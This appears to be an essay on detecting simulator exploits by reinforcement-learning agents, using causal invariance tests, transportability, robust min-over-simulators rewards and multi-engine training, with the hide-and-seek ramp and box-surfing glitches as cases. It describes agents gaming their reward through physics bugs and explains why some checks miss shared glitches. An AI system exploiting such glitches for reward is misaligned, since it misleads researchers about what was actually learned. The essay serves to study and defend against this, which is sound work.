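The method tests whether the environment makes no further difference to Y once the variables in a set S are known. It reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. At a confidence level of 95 percent, it has at most a 5 percent chance of naming a variable that isn't a cause of Y.

For example, a box that starts at speed v on a floor with friction μ slides a distance

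d = v² / (2μg)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second it slides about 0.5 metres if μ is 0.4, and about 1 metre if μ is 0.2. Speed alone doesn't pass in environments with different floors, but speed and friction together do. The box's colour may predict the distance in one environment, perhaps because somebody painted the heavily waxed boxes red, but that relation breaks in an environment with different paint.

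The guarantee assumes that the environments can differ in the values of Y's causes but not in how those causes produce Y. Simulator tests can easily break this assumption. A new engine changes the rule for sliding itself, so even the correct relation between speed, friction and distance may not hold exactly across engines. Researchers may have to settle for a coarser relation, such as that pushing a box moves it.

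The method doesn't require the environments to include the target. If a bug launches boxes from one corner in every version of the simulator, the corner passes the test and is listed as a cause. That conclusion is true of every environment tested, and the test can't distinguish a fault they all share from a law. Mixing engines doesn't help, because if every engine launches the box with certainty, every blend of them does too. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture can be closer to reality than any single engine, but they assume that reality lies closer to some blend of the engines than to any one of them.

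Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability deals with the step to the target. It begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. From this diagram, the theory determines whether an effect found in one setting can be worked out for the other. In a simple case, the settings differ only in how common each value of some variable z is, and the answer is

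P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

where P refers to the simulator and P* to the target. Suppose a push moves a simulated box 1 metre on a rough floor and 3 metres on a smooth one. If 80 percent of the target's floors are rough, the average there should be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 metres, whatever mix of floors the simulator used.

If the diagram marks the outcome as a possible difference between the systems, because the target may move boxes by a different rule, simulator experiments can't establish the effect in the target without data from it. This result is useful to an engineer who distrusts the contact model. But someone has to draw the diagram from knowledge of both systems. An engineer who has never thought about the movement rule won't mark it, and the formula will then carry the simulator's false effect over to the target.

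### Two artifacts, check by check

The next table gives the predicted outcome of each check for two artifacts from the hide-and-seek arena, a ramp forced through a wall and a seeker riding a box. The predictions are based on reasoning because no one has published a report of running these checks. They also assume that soft contacts let the ramp through.

| Check | Ramp through a wall | Box surfing |
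|---|---|---|
| Shorter time step | May stop | Continues |
| Energy audit | May pass | Passes if the agent's force counts as a motor |
| Momentum audit | Probably passes | Fails if only the floor may push the box and rider |
| Overlap between bodies | Fails | Passes |
| Second engine with harder contacts | Probably stops | Continues if engineers copy the movement rule |
| Random mass, friction and contact stiffness | Works in some settings | Works wherever the agent's force exceeds friction |
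| Contact model fitted to brief collisions | Probably little change | Continues |
| Corrected movement rule | Continues | Stops |

If the ramp jumps past the middle of the wall in a single time step, shorter steps would give the contact force time to stop it. But a steady push might squeeze the ramp through soft contacts at any time step, and then only stiffer contacts or another engine would stop it. The energy audit might not reveal this, because soft contacts behave somewhat like springs. The agent does work to push the ramp into the wall, and the wall returns some of that energy as the ramp comes out the other side.

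Box surfing is harder to catch. The most promising check is the momentum audit, which box surfing fails because the rider and box accelerate forwards while the floor's friction pulls them backwards. In the physical world, only the floor could push them forwards. But ordinary walking in the simulator also fails the audit, because it relies on the same one-sided force. To single out box surfing, someone would have to excuse that force for an agent on the ground but not for one on a box, and anyone who thought of that distinction would already have found the fault.

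A second engine probably wouldn't expose the mistake either. To make their comparison fair, Lei and colleagues gave every simulator the same description of the robot, its motors, its friction and gravity, as closely as each allowed. Matching simulators this way also copies the designers' mistakes, so a team that moved hide-and-seek to another engine would carry over the agent's force too.

The last row of the table suggests a different kind of test, in which researchers list the environment's hand-written rules and change them one at a time. This is practical because an environment has far fewer such rules than possible states, but the test misses any rule left off the list.

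### Rewarding only what survives

If real effects tend to survive variation, an obvious next step is to build the checks into the reward. An agent could try each behaviour in K versions of the simulator and earn only the lowest score:

robust reward = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

If an agent's score is its lowest result across several versions of the simulator, an exploit that fails in one version does not raise the score. This is stricter than ordinary domain randomisation, where a high score in some settings makes up for a low one in others.

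The objection is that the agent will now search for artifacts common to all the versions. Suppose 1 percent of behaviours trigger a high-scoring glitch in any one engine, but only 0.1 percent trigger one that works in all of them. The robust reward removes nine-tenths of the glitches, but a search ten times as long cancels that benefit. A set of 1,000 random behaviours still has a 63 percent chance of including at least one shared glitch, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. The checks can't detect these shared glitches, and a researcher may trust them more because they passed.

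The filter still makes most individual discoveries more reliable, although the objection is right about long searches. It removes numerical faults found in only one version of the simulator, so the remaining exploits are more likely to come from a rule or assumption shared by every version, which a person can check by reading. It also helps to reserve one engine for the final test, as Lei and colleagues did with MuJoCo. Once the agent earns reward in that engine too, a good score there is no longer independent evidence.

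Randomising the simulator creates a further problem for curious agents. Suppose the software picks a simulator version at random for each attempt without telling the agent, and pressing a crate into a corner launches it in only some versions. The repeatable glitch is now erratic. A reward for prediction error would stay high there, as it would for static on a television, so randomisation could draw the agent towards the places where the simulators differ. A reward for control would fall there, because the agent's action no longer determines the outcome. Randomisation therefore works better with a reward for control or for improvement in prediction than with one for prediction error itself.

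### The cost of being strict

The added computing time is the smallest drawback of training in several simulators. A round of training took Lei and colleagues 4.7 seconds in Genesis alone and only 5.0 seconds in all three simulators, because the simulators ran in parallel on separate hardware. Controllers trained in all three succeeded in 93 percent of runs in Isaac Gym, slightly below the 100 percent achieved by controllers trained only there.

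*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty et al., 2026) argues that efforts to make behaviours transfer can get in the way of learning them. Heavy randomisation makes policies overcautious, so many teams now tune one simulator to match their robot as closely as possible. This takes so much work that switching simulators becomes impractical, which the paper calls "simulator lock-in". Teams are also less likely to test in a second engine, because they would have to match that engine to the robot too.

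Their other complaint concerns exploration. A small robot that starts with random commands stutters on the spot, then takes quick little steps, and soon learns to stand and walk. A large one has trouble getting that far because the stiffness its joints need grows with the fourth power of its size, while the available motor torque grows only with the third. A robot twice as tall needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so random commands quickly push its motors to their limits. With realistic settings the robot learns slowly, and with softer ones it learns well but the result doesn't transfer. Lupu's team had good reason to stop their simulated robot from travelling by jitter, but banning all jitter from the start of training might also remove a useful step towards walking.

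Morgenstein and colleagues propose using two simulators for different stages of training. They first trained Apollo, a humanoid robot, to walk in an easy simulator without joint friction, delays or limits on torque and speed. A second network learned to predict how the robot's joints and body would move next. They then trained a new policy in a carefully matched MuJoCo model, rewarded it for reproducing the predicted movements, and ran it on the physical robot without further training.

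Three of the paper's four authors work at Apptronik, the company that makes Apollo, and the paper bases its position on this one case. It doesn't compare the method with training directly in the accurate simulator, so it can't show how much that usual approach slows learning. But splitting the work between two simulators would also suit a search for causal effects. The agent could explore in a permissive simulator, and each effect it found would then have to work in a stricter one. A leap that depended on impossible torque would fail the second test, but box surfing would still pass if both simulators used the same movement rule.
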